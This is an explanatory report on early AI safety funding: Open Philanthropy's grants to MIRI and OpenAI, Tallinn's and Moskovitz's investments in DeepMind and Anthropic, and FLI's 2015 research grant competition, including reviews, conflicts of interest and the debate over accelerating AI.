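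Dewey considered whether poor communication could explain the reviews and mostly rejected the idea. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, which he wouldn't have expected if they had misunderstood or disliked MIRI. He accepted that specialists could overlook good research. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance that most philosophers had ignored, but in that case he could rely on a few philosophers who had studied it closely and liked it. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who supported Agent Foundations. In 2017 he put the chance that the research would be very helpful at around 10 per cent.

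### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had around $2.5 million in reserve. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire another four to six full-time researchers, but decided against this mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

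One reason to give anything was that the review might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people qualified to assess the results. Traditional funders were also unlikely to support the research, even if it turned out to be valuable. The possibility of error is a good reason for a limited grant but not for indefinite support, since it applies to almost any research that outsiders find hard to understand. Open Philanthropy expected to stop renewing its support after two or three years unless MIRI made a stronger case.

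Open Philanthropy also wanted more people to work on AI safety. It thought MIRI would add researchers to the field without drawing many away from leading AI companies, where it guessed they would do more good. This was plausible because MIRI recruited people with unusual interests, but Open Philanthropy described this as an impression and had no figures on where MIRI's staff would otherwise have worked.

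Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's different approach. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about the chance of a catastrophic accident and about the usual safety methods. Open Philanthropy thought some researchers should concentrate on how those methods could fail, even if most of the field worked on improving them.

The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its past contributions. It had written in depth about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, and had helped to start CFAR. Rewarding past work can encourage other people to take up neglected problems, but past work is weak evidence of what the next $500,000 would achieve. Open Philanthropy partly answered this by arguing that MIRI had done good in unpredictable ways before and might do so again.

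Part of the grant paid MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. GiveWell already made "participation grants" to charities that took part in its investigations, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had put in several times the usual effort. Open Philanthropy didn't say how much of the $500,000 was for this effort, only that the effort alone wouldn't have justified the full amount.

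However, Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI might be damaging the field. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic style and some unprofessional behaviour had made AI researchers more dismissive of the risks, or reluctant to study them for fear of being associated with MIRI. A larger grant would also have looked like a stronger endorsement. Open Philanthropy chose an amount close to what it expected to give good academic researchers, though it didn't think MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs.

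### The larger grants of 2017 to 2020

In October 2017, a year later, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher, whom it didn't name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work.

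Most of the advisers still disagreed. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical but was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This fits hits-based giving, since one well-informed enthusiast can be a better guide to a long shot than the average of a dozen opinions. But a funder who keeps asking will probably find an enthusiast eventually, even if the work is poor. Open Philanthropy had a better reason to look again than wanting another opinion, because the full result had since been published and the outside reviewers in 2016 hadn't been able to assess it.

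Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like special approval. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

| Award | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, general support | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017, general support | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| Retraining programme | $150,000 | Not stated |
| 2019, general support | $2,652,500 | Two years |
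| 2020, general support | $7,703,750 | Two years |
| Total | $14,756,250 | |

The retraining grant paid for stipends and guidance for programmers considering a move into AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online copy of the grant record. The 2019 figure includes money Open Philanthropy added that November. An internal committee set the amounts in 2019 and 2020, and Open Philanthropy said the arguments for and against MIRI were basically unchanged. The support grew to several times its original size without a published review as thorough as the one in 2016, although Open Philanthropy had expected to do a deeper reassessment after two years.

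Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records $6,243,750 of the 2020 award. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other funders replaced the money. MIRI (2020) expected the award and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years. That implies a budget of around $7.3 million a year, more than three times its 2016 spending.

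MIRI lists a higher total from Open Philanthropy, $15,925,143, which is a difference of $1,168,893. Open Philanthropy's five grants to AI Impacts for its general work come to $1,166,893, and at least one of them went through MIRI, so MIRI's list probably includes money that it passed on to AI Impacts.

### Cryptocurrency donors

MIRI had wealthy cryptocurrency donors before Open Philanthropy's first grant. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, creator of the Ripple payment network, gave it $500,000 in XRP, the network's currency, as CoinDesk reported in *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (2014). Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, had given more than $1 million by early 2021, including a large gift to the 2017 fundraiser.

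The biggest gifts came in May 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a donation of digital tokens from an anonymous investor, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin gave another $4,378,159 in Ethereum's currency. The two gifts totalled almost $20 million, about a third more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI.

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the money in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The $2.5 million was about a third of MIRI's predicted annual budget for 2020 and 2021. MIRI therefore had a dependable income that didn't require Open Philanthropy's approval. It also sold the tokens, which removed the risk that their price would fall.

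Future gifts still depended on the cryptocurrency market. In December 2025, MIRI held its first public fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million. It raised $1.8 million from individual donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for a total of $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) mentions that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced donations.

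Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The anonymous donor was probably another cryptocurrency investor, since MIRI now lists an unnamed Ethereum investor among its largest donors and dates that person's support to 2026. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

MIRI was less independent of its former main funder than the cryptocurrency gifts might suggest. Moskovitz, whose fortune had already paid for most of the Open Philanthropy grants, provided about three-fifths of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in these months.

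### The change of strategy

MIRI and the reviewer who helped it win the 2017 grant considered logical induction the most successful result of the reviewed research. Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the paper that most impressed the outside reviewers in 2016, was trying to turn its idea into working software with money from FLI. Soares reported slow progress because the existing program needed a lot of development first.

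In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication the previous year. It had come to expect that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and it wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better. It continued some technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented their case to general readers.

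The change means that much of the benefit of the early grants may have come from keeping MIRI going. Open Philanthropy had partly anticipated this when it argued that MIRI might do good in unexpected ways. Donors who disagree with MIRI's policy proposals could count the same result as a harm. The change doesn't prove that the 2016 reviewers were right about Agent Foundations, because MIRI could believe the research was valuable and still decide there was too little time to finish it.

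The two-year grant of 2020 would normally have run out before MIRI changed direction, so the 2021 gifts probably paid for more of the new work. MIRI had described those gifts as contributions to its "research program", but its announcement mentioned no restriction on the kind of work either gift could fund.

### Judging research without accepted standards

Open Philanthropy put far more effort into this review than most funders could devote to a $500,000 grant, and it still couldn't settle whether the research was good. More reviewers of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Computer scientists could check the proofs and say whether the problems interested their field, but the main disagreement was about which problems would matter for AI systems that didn't yet exist.

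Given the favourable reviewer's qualifications, relying on their review in 2017 was a reasonable attempt to deal with the difficulty of judging MIRI's research. A funder needs someone who understands the purpose of the work and can judge its technical quality. But people already interested in AI safety are more likely to sympathise with an AI safety organisation, while people who aren't may reject the purpose before they consider the results.

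Dewey suggested a more practical kind of evidence. He would become more confident that complete mathematical theories of reasoning could help with advanced AI systems if researchers could use one to predict, explain or fix a problem in an existing system. He had found no example of this. MIRI could fairly object that it was trying to understand reasoning in principle and had never promised a tool for current software. The funder and the research group would then need to agree, before the work began, on some other result that would change the funder's mind. A general-support grant allows such an agreement but doesn't require it.

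## Grants to and investments in AI laboratories

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a laboratory that was itself trying to build advanced AI. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. About six months earlier, Open Philanthropy had limited its first grant to MIRI to $500,000 because it had doubts about MIRI's research.

The case for such a grant is that safety organisations such as MIRI or FHI could publish a method for making AI safer, but only the developer can decide to use it or to delay a release for more testing. A board of directors can question those decisions and dismiss the chief executive. One director has only one vote, so most of a director's influence comes from access to information and from persuading colleagues. A donor can also buy shares in a laboratory, which may bring a board seat or regular contact with the founders.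 Both grants and investments help the developer whose decisions the donor wants to influence.

### The terms of the OpenAI grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders included Musk, who had paid for most of FLI's research awards. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), careful analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

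OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this broader proposal. A grant for the research alone would not have given Open Philanthropy a role in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, although it thought general support would probably be useful on its own.

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation outside universities and government that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. The company Vicarious may also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident. Open Philanthropy thought a leading laboratory could offer safety researchers good careers, make their subject more respectable and help shape policy if transformative AI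 seemed close.

When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be safer. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, but it expected there might be more.

### Why the sum was so large

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to surprise readers and said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but it gave some reasons.

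Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly because it thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. If that happened, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of affecting such an organisation. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be useful in more situations than any single line of research.

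Open Philanthropy was also less worried than usual about making a recipient dependent on it, because OpenAI had other large funders.

These are good reasons to want a board seat, but they don't explain why it should cost $30 million. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether OpenAI would have accepted less. Each year's payment was more than twenty times what Farquhar expected OpenAI's safety team to cost in 2017, so most of the money presumably supported the laboratory's ordinary AI research.

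The grant's importance to OpenAI depends on whether it is compared with the money pledged to OpenAI or the money OpenAI spent. Hoffman mentions that it was only about 3 per cent of OpenAI's eventual endowment, based on the $1 billion its backers had promised. But OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million would have covered almost a third of that.

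### The personal ties

When Open Philanthropy published the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Paul Christiano and her brother Dario. It also disclosed that both men worked at OpenAI as researchers and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

A particular problem was that at least two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked for OpenAI, which would receive the grant. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its advisers' opinions in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates, and it consulted them again about the grant. They were probably right about which laboratories were ahead, since few informed people in 2017 would have left either one off the list. Whether the partnership was worth $30 million was much harder to judge, and independent advice would have been more valuable on that question. Open Philanthropy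 also talked to safety organisations and other laboratories, but it didn't publish their views.

Open Philanthropy saw the friendships partly as an advantage because they would help the two organisations talk frankly. Disclosing the ties at least let outsiders take them into account.

The ties make the funder's favourable opinion of OpenAI's leaders weaker evidence than the same opinion from a stranger, though they don't show that anyone acted improperly.

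### The objection about legitimacy

Hoffman thought the low price was a bad sign. He reasoned that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else in return for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. He worried that people deciding where to give or work would later see OpenAI among the AI safety grants and take this as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also funded many of the groups best placed to criticise OpenAI, so if those groups stayed quiet, outsiders might think that everyone in the field approved.

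Some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders, plenty of promised money and the staff it wanted, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Another possibility was that OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice and would have given him a board seat without a donation, but asked for one so that it could more easily refuse other people. Defenders of the grant also argue that young organisations often give board seats to their major backers, and that OpenAI wouldn't have thought it was giving up much.

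Open Philanthropy had worried that a larger grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement. By the same reasoning, giving OpenAI $30 million would look like a very strong endorsement, though Hoffman's argument doesn't establish what OpenAI wanted. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading laboratory that took safety seriously would make the subject more respectable among AI researchers. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

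### What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years. It published the questions it intended to ask, and later events help answer them.

There is little public evidence on whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded before OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, Karnofsky said his seat on OpenAI's board had brought benefits and had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage, but he gave no examples. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, so it's unclear whether he considered the grant one of Open Philanthropy's better ones. The grant's defenders say he made sure that safety and governance got attention and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. That may well have been useful, but board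 discussions are confidential, and no one has publicly identified a decision that would have gone differently without him.

OpenAI also clearly remained one of the few leading AI research groups. It went on to release ChatGPT, and by 2025 it was worth about $500 billion. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, and few people would have paid so much to act on that judgement in 2017. OpenAI's success made influence over it more valuable, but also made any mistake in helping it more serious.

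Open Philanthropy also planned to ask how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders. In 2017 it thought its values and theirs were very similar. A few years later Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start a competitor, Anthropic. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* cites people familiar with the matter who said the group left partly because it thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Open Philanthropy may have overestimated its agreement with OpenAI as a whole because the people it knew best there were among those who shared its concerns.

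The departures also created a conflict of interest for Karnofsky. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic, and he left OpenAI's board in 2021. OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining the board. Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, according to doc.surf's *Helen Toner*, an online encyclopedia entry. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and was now at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, so the board kept a director with concerns similar to Karnofsky's.

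In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She said at the time that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. Most of the staff wanted Altman back, and he returned within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director with links to effective altruism, then left the board.

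The crisis is evidence that the seat carried formal power, since Toner's vote helped to remove the chief executive. It also exposed a weakness in the original plan, because a board that dismisses someone still needs staff and investors to accept the decision. By 2023 many employees had a financial interest in the company's success, which few people could have expected when OpenAI was a small non-profit. A fair assessment of the 2017 grant also has to allow for luck. If Altman had not returned, the grant might now look like one of the most consequential in the field, though not necessarily a beneficial one.

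The last test for renewal was whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. The answer depends partly on OpenAI's change of corporate form in 2019, when it created a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit's board, to raise money for computing. Karnofsky was a director at the time, but his part in the decision is unclear.

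A second restructuring, in 2025, weakened but did not end this arrangement. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and would get more shares if the company's value rose tenfold within 15 years. According to *OpenAI*, a podcast summary from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the foundation has direct power over safety decisions through a Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won the right to regular meetings and to 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

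Open Philanthropy disclosed Christiano's ties to Karnofsky in 2017. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and this committee, and the foundation has made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment may please people who wanted a safety researcher in such a position, but there is no sign that it resulted from the grant.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI is a positive force overall. Karnofsky credits it with setting important precedents, and argues that if it didn't exist, a less careful company would probably be doing similar work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of rushing ahead.

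### Tallinn's shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

Several years before the OpenAI grant, Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Tallinn told Semafor that he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning that a less worried investor couldn't buy the shares he held. He also wanted to be able to talk to the people building the technology.

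Tallinn's shares in DeepMind seem to have brought him little influence there. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company, says the founders didn't want to listen to Tallinn and didn't. His comment appears in *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, a summary by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR of a 2026 Wall Street Journal profile. The investment may have helped Tallinn indirectly, because DeepMind's success gave him more standing with other founders.

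Tallinn later offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and met its staff regularly, but he didn't put money in. When he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving to start a company, Tallinn contacted him immediately. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He didn't take a board seat and instead argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy.

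Reports differ on what Anthropic was worth at the time. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, from the data company PitchBook, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public. Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million in total, including in a 2022 round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, and that he now owns 1.15 per cent. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that this stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times his estimated investment, at the share price Anthropic set for its stock market debut in November 2026. He can't sell for several months after the debut.

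Tallinn's share of Anthropic fell as the company's value rose, because later investors bought newly issued shares. For example, if an investor owns 10 per cent of a company and it issues enough new shares to make up a fifth of the enlarged total, the investor's stake falls to 8 per cent. After four such rounds, it is about 4 per cent. The stake may be worth far more than before, but it carries less than half its original share of the votes. Tallinn acknowledged in 2026 that individual shareholders had less say as Anthropic expanded.

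By 2023 Tallinn had decided that his plan had failed. FLI, which he had co-founded, organised an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. Anthropic didn't sign, saying it had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory, but he doubted that anyone should be building such systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that developers could use to train them. He has since warned on the podcast Manifold about AI that could build its own infrastructure and no longer need people.

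Tallinn reportedly hopes to direct the profits from his Anthropic stake to non-profits working on AI safety, and his published list of donations includes about $170 million to that cause so far. Rauno Miljand, who helps run his investment firm, says he has been working out how to use the Anthropic money for humanity's benefit. Neither statement commits Tallinn to giving a particular share. Miljand also said that he and Tallinn would have reason to celebrate if the stake became worthless, since this would probably mean nobody had reached superintelligence yet.

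### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz joined the same 2021 round. NDTV Profit describes him as investing through Open Philanthropy, but Forbes India's *Change agents* presents the investment as his own. Tuna told the magazine she and Moskovitz had backed OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that such laboratories would make money. The OpenAI grant was a gift, so neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

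The Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said this would let them put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple also fund research, policy advocacy and lobbying meant to influence AI companies, so if they had kept a large personal stake in one, critics could have said that they would gain from rules that favoured it.

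The transfer removes most of the personal gain but doesn't make their giving independent of Anthropic. If the vehicle keeps its shares, the money available for future grants will still depend partly on how well the company does. The vehicle could sell the shares to avoid this, but would lose any influence they carry.

All seven of Anthropic's founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the promised shares at $112 billion.

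### The dispute over speeding up AI

In 2011, Tallinn questioned Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute and also had a phone call with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. According to the call transcript quoted by ERR, Tallinn thought he had a double-digit percentage chance of dying in a catastrophe caused by AI, and compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

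Critics of the later grants and investments similarly argue that funding a laboratory helps it build powerful systems sooner and pushes its competitors to hurry. Karnofsky accepts that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He and the critics disagree about how much difference the money made and whether the benefits were worth it.

Defenders of the $30 million grant to OpenAI say the laboratory would have existed without it. They think OpenAI would probably have raised its next funding round and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019, or its original backers would have given more. If so, the grant hardly accelerated OpenAI and may have delayed its move into business.

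Critics answer that the results of AI research are hard to predict, so extra money buys extra chances of a breakthrough. If each major experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of success, a laboratory with $100 million has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises this to about 73 per cent. But a laboratory with $1 billion is almost certain to succeed even without the extra money. The effect of the grant therefore depends heavily on how much of the promised $1 billion OpenAI could actually have spent.

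Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant may have had a larger effect through recruitment than through the money itself, by persuading talented researchers that OpenAI was a good place for someone worried about AI. Some of those who joined worked on safety, and others helped make the systems more capable. Many would have joined anyway, so the effect on recruitment is even harder to estimate than the effect of the money.

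A small acceleration could still be a good trade if it made the leading laboratory noticeably more careful. If transformative AI was 20 years away, speeding it up by 0.1 per cent would bring it forward by about a week. Most people worried about AI would probably give up a week for that extra care, but they would be much less willing to give up a year. Open Philanthropy didn't discuss this trade-off in its public explanation of the grant, which is a serious omission because much of the case for the grant depended on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon.

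The argument that someone else would have funded the laboratory anyway is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI had wealthy backers before Open Philanthropy funded it, whereas Tallinn led the round that gave Anthropic its first large sum. He worried at the time that he was contributing to "proliferation", because another laboratory would mean more competition. But he credits Anthropic with holding back its Claude chatbot to address safety concerns, and with developing a way to make AI models follow a written set of principles.

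Tallinn's argument about displacing careless investors also conflicts with another account of the investment. People familiar with it told CNBC, according to NDTV Profit, that he didn't expect to make a profit. If Anthropic looked like a poor investment in 2021, ordinary investors may not have been waiting to take his place, and his money probably helped the company start sooner or grow faster. If they were waiting, his money did little to speed up AI development, but Anthropic also needed him less and had less reason to listen to him.

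## Research competitions, pooled funds and regranting

Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI, OpenAI and the new university centres one at a time. This is too slow for a donor with hundreds of applicants who each want a fairly small sum. FLI faced this problem on a large scale after Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015, and responded by running an academic competition. Later donors used a pooled fund with a few managers, or a calculation that combined several advisers' opinions.

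### The 2015 competition

Musk's gift followed a conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 people spent three days discussing the future of AI. Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits Tallinn with paying for the whole event. When FLI announced the gift on 15 January, CSER (2015) expected most of the money to go to technical research and the rest to subjects such as economics, law and policy.

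FLI published its call for proposals a week later. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) put the funding available for a first round at about $6 million. A small team could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a new centre for AI policy for up to $1.5 million. The research had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI went far beyond its abilities at the time.

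The competition had two stages. Applicants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and the lead researcher's CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them and adjust their budgets. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, and the grants began on 1 September.

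The reviewers' main test was the expected benefit per dollar. They considered the quality of the science, the team's qualifications and whether the work might open up new lines of research. They also multiplied the chance of success by its importance, so a risky project could rank above a safe one if its success would matter more. FLI preferred research that the National Science Foundation and other ordinary funders would probably reject. This was sensible for a donor who wanted to add to existing research, but it required the reviewers to guess whether another agency would fund the same proposal.

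Nearly 300 teams applied and asked for $105 million between them, about fifteen times what FLI awarded. It chose 37.

| Type of award | Number | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76 million | $20,000 to $342,727 |
| Centre at Oxford and Cambridge | 1 | $1.50 million | |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | $69,000 to $180,000 |
| Total | 37 | $6.70 million | |

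FLI's annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to only $6.70 million. FLI's current web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Excluding the centre's award, the listed awards come to $5.2 million, close to the total implied by Farquhar's entries for FLI's projects.

The largest project award went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, for research on how AI systems could learn human values. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices that allow for mistakes and procrastination. According to Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, existing methods assumed that people always choose the best plan. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 to develop systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar, act cautiously and ask a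 person for help.

Ten of the 32 research projects received less than the call's approximate minimum of $100,000. AI Impacts received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this to pay a part-time researcher for about a year.

The $1.5 million award created a joint centre of FHI and CSER, with Bostrom as lead investigator. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a £1 million grant for policy and technical research. The centre received 22 per cent of the money, close to the one-fifth that FLI had expected to spend on policy. Conferences and education received 7 per cent, about half the expected share.

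FLI chose the grant recipients and advised a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the payments. Fortune (2015) reported the whole $7 million as part of Musk's gift, although more than $1 million came from Open Philanthropy.

### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million

Open Philanthropy waited to see the applications before offering money. Howie Lempel read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and the staff concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects without funding. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. They attended the panel's meeting in June and focused on proposals near the cut-off. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) says that $1,186,000 was enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

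By waiting, Open Philanthropy could confirm that there was a funding shortage before paying to cover it. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million from the start, and Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that anyone would raise the total.

Musk's money also came with the condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel wanted to fund three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $1 million in total, the full cost would be $5.5 million, less than the $6 million available. But the first year would cost $2.5 million, exceeding the annual limit, and $500,000 would go unused in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit, so it could cover the extra cost in the first year. Lempel also rearranged the budgets of about ten projects to spread their costs over three years.

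This was the first formal call for proposals in AI safety and the first to seek out mainstream academics. Open Philanthropy also contributed because it worried that good researchers might lose interest in the subject if FLI rejected them. This is plausible, but the extra money could reassure only a few people, because FLI still turned down almost nine in ten applicants.

Open Philanthropy also hoped that the possibility of a grant would give it more say in the process, and it did. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four eventually won grants.

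### Weak points of the competition

The procedure was familiar to academics, but FLI had to complete it in about five months with a mostly volunteer staff. Some applicants didn't know which research was eligible, and others were unsure whether to negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15 per cent cap on overheads.

A more serious problem was the advice to finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The first-round reviewers had suggested this, presumably because smaller awards would let FLI fund more teams. But finalists still had to write a long proposal, now for what looked like a small sum. Divided among all the applicants, the awards came to about $22,000 each. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open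 Philanthropy suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small was partly responsible. It also thought this pressure might help explain why relatively few projects were on deep learning.

FLI had mixed incentives as an intermediary because it needed to tell Open Philanthropy about weaknesses in the proposals while also asking it to fund them. FLI's early estimate of the number of high-quality proposals led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong ones than it found when it read them.

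The field was also small enough that many of the people involved knew each other. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition while working at FHI, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants were current or former employees or associates of FHI, and another was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety, but its own ties to people involved make that opinion less convincing.

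### What the 37 projects produced

After 18 months, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, just over one per project, and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended. These counts measure how active the researchers were, but not whether the papers made AI safer or would have appeared without the grants.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* sorts many of the projects by how useful they seemed.

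| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Worth considering for direct funding, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Likely to have done similar work anyway |
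| CFAR and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These groups account for 29 of the 37 projects if none of them overlap. The first 13 projects, about a third of the total, were the clearest successes on this assessment. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the individual ratings because it hadn't studied the projects in depth. Dewey had joined its staff by then, so he was helping to evaluate a competition he had helped to run.

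Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight projects had been below the cut-off before it offered its grant. Six of them had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is a decent result for projects that were nearly rejected and cost an average of roughly $148,000 each. It may overstate the grant's effect, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth his time.

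The update also reports that some researchers seemed to have applied the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. A specialist in checking software for errors, for example, can truthfully say that AI systems need checking and then carry on as before. This is hard for any competition to avoid, because reviewers can judge whether a proposal fits the topic but can't easily find out what the applicant would do without the grant. Low budgets may have made the problem more likely. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost, and few professors will change their research direction for that amount.

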